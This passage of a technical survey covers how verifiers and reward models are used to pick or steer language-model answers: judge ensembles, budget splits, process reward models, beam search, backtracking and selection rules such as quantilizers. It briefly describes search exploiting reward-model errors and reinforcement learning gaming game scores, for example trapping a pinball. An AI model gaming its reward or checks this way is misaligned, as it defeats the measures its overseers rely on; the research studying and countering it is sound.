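Iyengar tested this on verdicts from eight language models, with each call going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fool at least six of the eight judges, and a vote makes their acceptance nearly certain. The precision limit fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely moved. Success changed by at most 0.3 points, so the eight extra calls per candidate made almost no difference.

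On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, extra calls did help. The judges' verdicts on wrong answers were more split there, and a majority vote of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call. The limit rose on 86% of the questions, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

### Combining different judges

Using several judges that make different mistakes helps more than asking one judge repeatedly. Asking the same model in different ways can also help. For one Qwen-1.5 model, Song and colleagues found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.39 between its quick probability, written verdict and written mark. Keeping only the answers that passed several of these checks improved accuracy, as long as each check was useful by itself.

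A plain average gives the worst judge as much weight as the best. Weaver, released by Saad-Falcon and colleagues in 2025, instead combines many weak judges using some labelled answers. In Iyengar's comparison, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when using the eight judges' verdicts. On GPQA, though, it was right about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one of those judges.

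Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, estimate how good each judge is without any labels. They build on a method by Jaffe and colleagues from 2015, which works from how often judges agree. Let d be a judge's true-accept rate minus its false-accept rate, and suppose that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges then agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the answer is correct. If we record acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, the covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2 is

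c₁₂ = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

With a third judge, we can isolate the first one's quality:

c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = p(1 − p) × d₁²

If half of the answers are correct and the three covariances are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, the left-hand side is 0.16 and d₁ is 0.8. In practice p is unknown, but we can estimate it from the pattern of agreement within groups of three judges. The method must also assume that more than half of the judges are better than chance, because otherwise it couldn't tell a panel of good judges from a panel of bad ones.

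Judges also agree when they make the same mistakes, and the calculation then counts that agreement as accuracy. On Weaver's data, the original method did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE therefore first adjusts each judge's threshold for accepting an answer, so that the pattern of agreement is as close as possible to that of independent judges. It then estimates the judges' error rates, uses them to give each answer a provisional probability of being correct, and fits the final weights to those probabilities.

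FUSE was competitive with Weaver, which needs labels, and beat plain averaging and majority voting in every setting but one. The exception was a set of olympiad problems on which the plain average was about as good as any combination of those judges could be. Like any method that doesn't use labels, FUSE can't detect a mistake that all the judges share, because their agreement is the only evidence it has.

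### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

Computation used for checking could instead generate more answers. If a judge call takes as much computation as generating an answer, the computation needed to generate 64 answers is enough for 32 candidates with one judge call each, or six candidates with nine calls each.

Singhi and colleagues proposed a rule for this trade-off in 2025. As Iyengar describes it, the number of solutions should grow as C^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the budget. Ten times the budget would mean about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

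Iyengar prefers to measure first. His planner starts with a pilot, usually 32 answers to each of a set of problems with known solutions. From these it estimates how much the problems vary in difficulty and how often the judges accept right and wrong answers. It then predicts the success rate for each way of dividing the budget and chooses the highest. This table gives the percentage points that each approach lost on new problems, compared with the best division in hindsight:

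| Approach | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Iyengar's planner | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rule from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Nine judge calls per answer was the worst choice on both sets. On GPQA, extra calls help when the number of candidates is fixed, but nine per answer leave too little of the budget for generating candidates.

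In a further test on MATH, the rule from Singhi and colleagues lost 12 points. This is weak evidence against the rule itself, because Iyengar's adaptation always used the strongest model, and the smallest budgets did not cover even one of that model's answers. Iyengar points out that Singhi and colleagues had designed the rule for a single model.

The planner can work well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. If it overestimates every option by ten points, it still picks the right one. In its MATH test, the largest forecast error averaged 11 points, but the planner lost only 0.5 points. Its forecasts of the gain from extra checking must allow for judges being less reliable on some problems than others. When Iyengar assumed the same error rates for every GPQA question, the planner predicted a gain of 10 points from nine calls with 64 candidates, about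 twice the actual gain.

A team needs problems with known answers to run such a pilot. Without them, it can't easily tell whether extra calls will help, as they do on GPQA, or be wasted, as they are on MATH-500.

### Choosing among a coding agent's attempts

Coding agents often make several attempts at the same task, and a language model can choose among the attempts by reading the edits. Iyengar analysed 22 attempts by an open coding agent at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judge ran no code and estimated the probability that each edit was correct.

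Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same issue, this judge scored the right one higher about 75% of the time. If the agent solves an issue half the time, choosing between two attempts with this judge raises success to 62.5%, while a perfect judge would raise it to 75%. The judge's accuracy is slightly higher, at 79%, when the two attempts can come from different issues, because edits to easy issues tend to get higher scores. That tendency doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same issue.

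Picking at random from the attempts that scored above the best threshold beat picking at random from all attempts by only 3.6 points, averaged over budgets of 1 to 16 attempts. The best threshold changes with the number of attempts. Iyengar's planner used no judge for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more, and came within 0.3 points of the best possible choice. A fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.6 points, most of the 3.6-point gain. The agent solved only about a third of the issues on its first attempt, far fewer than the best agents of 2026. If the pattern Zhou and colleagues found also holds for code, a stronger agent's mistakes would be harder for the same judge to catch.

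Better selection could still add a lot. In SWE-bench Verified, 474 of the 500 issues were solved by at least one of 175 submitted systems, so a perfect judge choosing among all their edits would reach 95%. On 67 issues, however, fewer than one system in twenty succeeded, so the judge would have to find a correct edit, if there was one, among more than 160 wrong ones.

### Law and research proposals

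No program can test a legal argument or a research plan, so a judge has to rely on reading it. Law exams, however, include multiple-choice questions with known answers. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) used five sets of these questions to compare reward models with a majority vote over up to 16 answers. When Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters wrote the answers, a general-purpose reward model did no better than the vote.

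A 70-billion-parameter reward model with some legal training did better. Its relative gain in accuracy over the vote was 4.5% when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, 2.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.2% with a 70-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, the whole gain came from a test with 32 options per question, where the vote did badly and the reward model improved on it by 10%. Accuracy on that test was only about 20%, so the gain was about two percentage points. On the other four tests, the relative difference ranged from −2.1% to 0.6%.

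Research proposals are harder to judge because experts disagree about them. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B rejected only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A stricter prompt raised this to 55.6% but lowered the model's acceptance of sound proposals from 100% to 74.4%. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 1.06 under the ordinary prompt and by 1.7 under the stricter one.

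*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well newer models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who felt strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

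On random pairs, an accuracy of 60% would imply a ρ of 0.31, and picking the best of ten proposals would raise quality by about half a standard deviation. The real gain is probably smaller, because the benchmark leaves out the close calls. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different prompts. If those 74 are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt, as they do in best-of-n. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on same-prompt pairs the models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the prompt.

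The human figure is also uncertain. To estimate it, Baig and colleagues took one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion pair, so different people may have scored the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to give a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and could not search the web.

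Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the models' ranking is unreliable.

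## Using a verifier to steer each step of a solution

Best-of-n generates every candidate in full, including those that go wrong in the first line. If a verifier could spot the mistake there, the system could abandon that attempt and use the computation on more promising ones. But the verifier would then have to judge the solution at every step, often before it is clear how it will turn out.

### Process reward models

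A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early PRM, which came from OpenAI. People read solutions to MATH problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers favored wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, because those exposed the model's errors. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

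The PRM was trained to predict the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Lightman and colleagues used it only to rank finished solutions. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead grew with n. The two reward models were trained on different data, but the PRM also did clearly better in a smaller comparison where both were trained on the same solutions.

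Having people label every step is expensive, so many later projects generate the labels automatically. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, the model writes several endings from each partial solution, and the label is the share of endings that reach the right answer. For example, if six out of eight do, the label is 0.75. This measures the model's chance of success from that point, which researchers call the value of the partial solution. Value can differ from correctness, because a correct first step has a low value if it leads to a method the model can't carry out, and a mistake can have a high value if the model usually corrects it later.

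### Beam search on a short problem

The most common way to steer with a PRM is beam search, which extends several partial solutions, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. Suppose a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after making 48, selling three quarters of them in the morning and selling half of the rest in the afternoon. The system considers four partial solutions at a time and keeps the best two. The scores in this example are invented.

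| Round | Partial solution | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: The baker sells 36 rolls in the morning. | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | B: A quarter of the rolls, 12, are left at noon. | 0.8 | Yes |
| 1 | C: Half of 48 is 24, so 24 sell in the afternoon. | 0.3 | No |
| 1 | D: The baker sells 3/4 + 1/2 = 5/4 of the rolls. | 0.1 | No |
| 2 | A, then: That leaves 12 at noon. | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | A, then: Half of 36 is 18, so 18 sell in the afternoon. | 0.4 | No |
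| 2 | B, then: Half of 12 is 6, so 6 sell in the afternoon. | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | B, then: 48 − 12 = 36 are left. | 0.2 | No |

In the third round, both surviving solutions arrive at the right answer, 6. Best-of-4 would have written C and D out to the end, while beam search used that computation to try two continuations each of A and B. But if the verifier had scored C and D highest in the first round, both surviving solutions would have started with a mistake, and the later rounds could not have brought A or B back.

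### Where guided search won and lost in 2024

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared beam search with best-of-n on the same 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2. They first tried a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels, but even best-of-n exploited its errors, probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and looked different from PaLM 2's. So they trained a PRM on automatic labels for PaLM 2's own solutions.

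With a budget of 64 and four continuations per step kept, the beam search samples 64 first steps, keeps the best 16 and writes four next steps for each, which makes 64 again. It ends with up to 64 solutions. Both methods choose the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score.

At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. As the budget grew towards 256 samples, its lead shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-n. The pattern depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often PaLM 2 solved each problem in 2,048 tries. On the easiest two fifths of problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two fifths, it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Choosing the method by difficulty came close to matching best-of-n while using a quarter as many samples, not counting the computation needed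 for the 2,048 tries.

Lookahead search writes up to a few steps beyond each candidate before scoring it, which should make the scores more accurate. With the same amount of compute, it generally did worse than the simpler methods, partly because the extra steps use up compute. Snell and colleagues also found signs that search was exploiting the PRM. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

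### Why errors compound

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the verifier keeps the right branch 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability that it keeps the right path through all ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Over 20 steps, the probability falls to about 36%. To keep the right path through ten steps 95% of the time, the verifier would need to be about 99.5% accurate at each step.

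Each selection also favours partial solutions that the verifier overrates, for the same reason that the winner of best-of-n tends to have too high a score. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this for a verifier with normally distributed noise in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. Writing more continuations at each step makes it more likely that one of them can still lead to the right answer, but also that noise gives a high score to one that can't. If the model rarely writes a good continuation, the verifier can end up selecting one of these overrated ones.

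Keeping more partial solutions helps, because the search then fails at a step only if enough bad ones outscore every good one to take all the places. Suppose one of ten candidates is good, and its average score is one standard deviation of the noise above the others'. Keeping only the top-scored candidate retains the good one 34% of the time, and keeping the top four retains it 75% of the time. Even 75% is far too low for a long solution if only one good candidate appears at each step.

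Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a limit on the number of candidates per step. If a good candidate is better than the rest by Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the limit is

1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

When Δ equals σ, this is fewer than three candidates. The formula gives roughly the number of candidates at which the best bad one starts to outscore the good one on average. Search can still help beyond that number. In the example with ten candidates, taking the top-scoring one is right 34% of the time, while a random pick is right 10% of the time. The formula assumes that only one candidate is good, however many the model writes.

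Their experiments show how much the verifier matters. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions from ten subjects, keeping up to four partial solutions. When a process reward model (PRM) scored the partial solutions, keeping four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over sampling a single solution. When each model used its own confidence in the text as the score, one model gained nothing and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points.

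### Scaling flaws

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether guided search keeps its advantage in coverage as the number of finished solutions grows. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. The verifier was either a PRM, which predicted whether each step was correct, or a value model, which predicted the chance of reaching the right answer.

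With one finished solution, guided search was well ahead of sampling without a verifier. With 32, it was behind on both datasets. This table gives its lead in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH's five official difficulty levels:

| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
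| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Guided search did worse even though it generated several times as much text, because it wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that had used the value model. They had the generator finish each partial solution up to 16 times and called it valid if any ending was right. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had valid partial solutions at some step and dropped them all. This happened most often when few of the candidates were valid. Giving the verifier more candidates for the first step, up to 256, hardly improved its selection and sometimes made it worse. Performance with 32 solutions also fell further behind on problems from a difficulty level that the researchers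 had left out of training.

Snell and colleagues found that search helped most on fairly hard problems, while Yu and colleagues found that it did the most damage on hard ones. Much of the difference probably comes from what they measured. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is right, and the varied solutions produced by sampling without a verifier raise it. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final pick, so a rare right answer counted only if the PRM selected it. Guided search can therefore have lower coverage than unguided sampling but higher accuracy. Coverage is the better guide for code with reliable tests or proofs in Lean, where a correct solution can be recognized once it is found, so a search that drops the only valid path can leave a solvable problem unsolved.

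Both verifiers in the study were small, and the PRM's training labels were noisy and incomplete. Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would remove the problem.

### Results with newer PRMs

Newer PRMs have not made guided search reliably better than best-of-n. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested several search methods on 23 mathematical reasoning problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM released for it. None beat best-of-n, although they used more compute. The PRM's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Joo and Klabjan, by contrast, assume that noise shrinks as the answer gets closer. If the scores do become less reliable with depth, the calculation with a constant 95% underestimates the effect on long solutions.

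PRMs can also fail outside the subject they were trained on. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter PRM for mathematics guided beam search on data-analysis tasks, and accuracy went from 33.6% to 30.9% to 32.4% as the budget grew. A 4-billion-parameter PRM built for data analysis did better at every budget. The training method also matters within mathematics. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several ways of training a PRM from the same base model, and the best beat a value model by 4.9% on two sets of problems when the search considered 48 candidates per step.

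Some PRMs give scores too coarse for careful ranking. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) found that the scores from GenPRM-7B were often close to 0 or 1. Search could use them to discard clearly bad partial solutions, but not to identify the most promising of the rest.

Joo and Klabjan try to make search safer without changing the PRM. Similar partial solutions tend to share the same scoring error, so keeping several of them is risky. Their method subtracts a penalty from the total score of the partial solutions it keeps, and the penalty is larger when those solutions resemble one another. If B is the assumed size of the verifier's error, the penalty is 2B for two near-copies and about 1.4B for two unrelated solutions. An unrelated solution can therefore replace a near-copy if its score is less than about 0.6B lower. The method improved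 on ordinary PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

### Going back a step

Another remedy is to let the search undo its choices. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, do this with an algorithm called VGB, which adapts a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for random sampling. VGB moves through the tree of partial answers, and each move either adds a step or deletes the last one. It chooses at random, with these weights:

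- adding a step: the model's probability of writing that step × the verifier's score for the longer answer
- deleting the last step: the verifier's score for the current answer

If the verifier gives the exact value of each partial answer, the weights for adding a step sum to the weight for deleting one, so VGB deletes the last step half the time. But suppose VGB reaches a partial answer that scores 0.8, and the possible continuations average only 0.2. The verifier has probably overrated the partial answer, and VGB deletes the last step with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 20%.

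When the verifier overrates a partial answer, VGB moves into it more often but also moves back out more often by the same factor, which cancels the error. In the long run, VGB moves into a partial answer from the one before it at a rate proportional to the model's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for it, and moves back at the same rate. A finished answer has no continuations, so how often VGB visits it depends only on the model's probability of writing it and its own score. Errors in the scores of partial answers affect how long VGB takes to reach the final proportions of finished answers, but not the proportions themselves.

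A method that only moves forward has no such correction. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is right if it contains no c. The verifier is exact, except that it overrates partial strings ending in a by a small factor, say 1.1. Choosing each letter in proportion to the model's probability times the verifier's score then produces the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters has about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. Drawing whole strings until one is right would avoid this bias, but even a string of 100 letters would take about 4 × 10^17 tries on average.

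### What VGB guarantees

The main guarantee requires the verifier to score every partial answer within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value and to score finished answers exactly. The distribution of VGB's finished answers can then be made as close as we like to the one the model would produce if we kept only its right answers. For an answer of H steps, the number of moves in one run grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, so scores that can be off by up to a factor of two lead to 16 times as many moves as a perfect verifier. A run may also stop at an unfinished answer and have to be repeated, so the total number of moves grows roughly as H³.

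The assumption is strong, because a single partial answer that could succeed but scores zero violates it. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that requires the scores to be accurate only on average over partial answers that lead to good results, and doesn't require exact scores for finished answers. Under these conditions, VGB still produces most good answers reasonably often, but a further step, such as running best-of-n on its output, has to pick them out.

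VGB samples good answers in proportion to how likely the model is to write them, whereas beam search looks for the highest score. When answers have graded scores, beam search can fail even if the value of every partial answer is known exactly. Suppose one opening leads to an answer that scores 1 once in a million tries and otherwise to an answer that scores 0, while another opening always leads to an answer that scores two millionths. The second opening has twice the average score, so a narrow beam search drops the first. Sampling in proportion to value picks the first opening a third of the time, and sampling the later steps the same way then leads to the answer that scores 1.

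### Tests of backtracking

The tests in the original study were small. In one, a language model completed strings of 32 brackets so that every bracket closed correctly, starting from prefixes unlike most of its training data. The researchers compared VGB with methods that generate a block of brackets at a time and choose among up to 32 versions. No setting of those methods was clearly both more accurate and more varied than VGB. In another, a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than a forward-only method did, but the two were about equal on the types of data in the test cases and on how many were distinct.

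VGB can also work without a trained verifier. In a task to write sentences without the letter e, a simple rule scored each partial sentence by whether it had avoided the letter so far. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those of the standard method, which rules out forbidden letters during generation. Most of these improvements required extra computation, and none of the tests shows that VGB would beat best-of-n on competition mathematics with the same amount of computation.

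By late 2026, researchers had extended the method to other kinds of generator. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in the words of a text in any order, where going back means blanking out a word again. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to continuous data, where the generator gradually removes noise and going back means adding some again. In a two-dimensional test with large verifier errors, the distance between the samples and the correct distribution was 2.78 after the process had returned to a noise-free sample 512 times. After 32,768 returns it was 1.07, compared with 1.00 for an exact verifier. Several methods without this correction still produced the wrong proportions when the verifier's errors were large.

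## Selection rules that allow for judge error

Best-of-n picks the candidate with the highest score, which is also the score most likely to be much too high. When no better judge is available, a different selection rule can reduce the effect of such errors. Some rules spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates. Others use extra evidence, such as a second judge's scores or the number of times the model gave each answer.

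### Ten candidates and one outlier

In this invented example, a model makes ten attempts at a math problem whose correct answer is 12. Two reward models, A and B, score each attempt out of ten.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 12 | 15 | 90 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| A's score | 7.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
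| B's score | 7.0 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

Judge A scores the right answer, 12, above every wrong answer except 90, which it badly overrates, so best-of-10 with A returns 90. A majority vote returns 15, which is also wrong. Weighting the votes by A's scores still returns 15, with a total of 22.2 against 21.3 for 12. A random pick is right 30% of the time.

### Picking at random from the top share

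A quantilizer picks at random from a top-scoring share of the options, such as the top 10%. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015 for AI agents that choose between actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives an example in which the options are actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. With a language model, we can draw 100 answers and pick one at random from the ten highest-scoring.

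Picking at random from the top 10% of answers, as ranked by the judge, makes any answer at most ten times as likely as in a single draw. If some answers do harm that the judge doesn't notice, the expected harm is also at most ten times that of a single draw, however wrong the scores are. Picking from the top 1% raises the limit to 100 times.

Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit on harm but a lower expected score. When scores follow a normal distribution, its winner averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a random pick from the top 10% averages 1.75. Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score than picking randomly from the top 10%. However, that rule requires drawing extra candidates to find out where the top 10% begins.

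With the judge who misreads one letter in a hundred and gives it an enormous score, best-of-n gains at most 1.53σ, at 20 to 25 candidates, and nothing at 1,000. Picking at random from the top 5% of a large batch gains 1.72σ, and making the batch even larger doesn't reduce the gain. Misread letters are 1% of the batch, so they make up a fifth of the top 5%, and the rest of the top 5% is excellent. If we picked from the top 1% instead, nearly all the letters there would be misread ones and the gain would disappear. Whoever sets the cutoff therefore has to estimate the judge's errors and decide how much risk to accept, which *Embedded Agency* lists as an open problem.

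*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a bound for an agent that picks at random among states with a high observed reward. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most five of those readings are false, the agent's expected true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer may have no guarantee at all if the judge can greatly underrate answers as well as overrate them. Single draws might be acceptable on average only because some low-scoring letters are much better than their scores indicate. Picking from the top share discards those letters and keeps the overrated ones.

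MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the risk multiplies. If a system picks each of 20 steps from the top 10%, it can make a particular sequence of steps up to 10^20 times as likely as under ordinary sampling. Applying the rule once, to whole answers, avoids this.

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three games and did badly at the real task. Carey's quantilizers, which imitated only the top-scoring share of human play, did better. But they clearly beat imitation of all the human play in only one game, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

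With A's scores in the ten-candidate example, picking at random from the top three gives the right answer two times out of three.

### Capping the score

A cap treats every score above some limit as equal to the limit and breaks ties at random. With a cap of 7, candidates 1, 3 and 5 tie, so the result is again right two times out of three.

A cap makes sense if differences between very high scores are weak evidence of differences in quality. All scores above the cap count as equal, so the gain has a ceiling. If scores and quality are jointly normal, a cap at 1.5 standard deviations above the average score limits the gain to 1.94ρσ.

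Unlike a top share, a fixed cap doesn't adjust to the batch. Half of the candidates may reach it on an easy problem, but on a hard one perhaps only an overrated answer does, and that answer is then selected despite the cap.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to

exp(score/λ)

The temperature λ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes plain best-of-n, and as λ grows, it approaches a random pick.

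*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows, the output distribution approaches the one with the highest average score among all distributions with the same KL divergence from the model. If scores run from 0 to 1, the KL divergence between the output distribution and this optimal one is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Ten candidates lower this bound to 0.14 nats when λ is 0.5, but when λ is 0.1, it takes about 55,000 candidates to lower it to 0.1 nats.

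This result is about the judge's score, so it holds for any judge but doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same rule with imperfect judges, where it can reduce overoptimization.

Soft best-of-n works poorly when one score is an extreme outlier, because the weights grow exponentially with the score. In the ten-candidate example, a λ of 1 gives 90 a 79% chance of being selected and the right answer only 16%, which is worse than a random pick. No temperature raises the chance of selecting a right answer above about 35%.

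### Tuning on labelled answers

If we have a sample of answers with both judge scores and true-quality labels, we can look for the n or the temperature at which true quality peaks. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that does this using such a sample.

In best-of-n, the rate at which average quality changes with n equals the covariance, among winners, between quality and ln u, where u is the winner's percentile in the judge's ranking. Extra candidates therefore help as long as winners with higher percentiles also tend to be better, and average quality peaks when that relationship disappears.

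Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem that would make the search easy. It states that, as n grows, average quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. This would allow the same four patterns that Yano and colleagues describe for right and wrong answers. However, the theorem needs a condition that its statement leaves out. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the judge's ranking are right, that those in the top 0.1% are also right, and that all others are wrong. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

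0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

This rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to about 5% at n = 50, and passes 99% at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. A single change of direction is guaranteed only if average quality, plotted against the judge's percentile, changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a search that stops at the first peak can miss a better one.

Labelling is the main burden in tuning n. Computation is less of a problem because OpenAI's averaging formula estimates the result for every n from one batch of samples. A small labelled set may contain none of the rare errors that matter at large n. The n that is best on average may also be wrong for a particular prompt.

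Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws 1 + k candidates, where k follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If scores are expressed as percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Tuning μ therefore has almost the same effect as tuning the temperature of the ideal distribution that soft best-of-n approximates.

### Pessimistic selection

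Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how well any selection rule can do with a given judge. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the judge's score and true quality over the model's own answers. They also use a coefficient C to compare the model with a better system that we would like to match. C is the average, over the better system's answers, of how many times more likely that system is than the model to give each one. If the better system always gives one answer and the model gives it 10% of the time, C is 10.

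Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a shortfall in quality much smaller than √C × ε. For best-of-n, the shortfall has two parts. Too few candidates may not include a good one, a risk that shrinks roughly as C/n. Too many make the judge's errors worse. Since best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, the average squared error on the winner can be as high as nε². Apart from constants and logarithms, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is

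C/n + √n × ε

The best n is then about (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). On a scale from 0 to 1, with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.1, while the best possible rule could guarantee a shortfall of at most about 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n has this worse dependence on ε for every n.

Their alternative, pessimistic selection, gives each candidate a weight that rises in a straight line above a cutoff c:

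weight = (score − c)/β if the score is above c, and 0 otherwise

The system draws n candidates and sets c so that their weights average 1. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. A larger β makes the choice more cautious. With the right β, the shortfall stays within a constant factor of √C × ε however large n becomes.

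The number of candidates needed grows as 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for tuned best-of-n. The right β also depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. If β is set badly, the method's guarantee is weaker but still doesn't get worse as n grows.

In the ten-candidate example, a β of 1 gives a cutoff of 5.45. Picking in proportion to the weights then returns the right answer about half the time and returns 90 about 44% of the time. The outlier has less influence than in soft best-of-n because its extra score adds to its weight instead of multiplying it.

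### When plain best-of-n is already optimal

Best-of-n falls short of the limit when the better system is far more likely than the model to give some of its answers, even if C, the average ratio of their probabilities, is modest. This can't happen when answers are either right or wrong and the better system chooses among the right ones in proportion to the model's probabilities. The ratio is then the same for every right answer, and the chance of missing a right answer shrinks exponentially with n. Huang and colleagues prove that a well-chosen n, a modest multiple of C, achieves the limit up to a logarithmic factor. A much larger n can still make the result worse.

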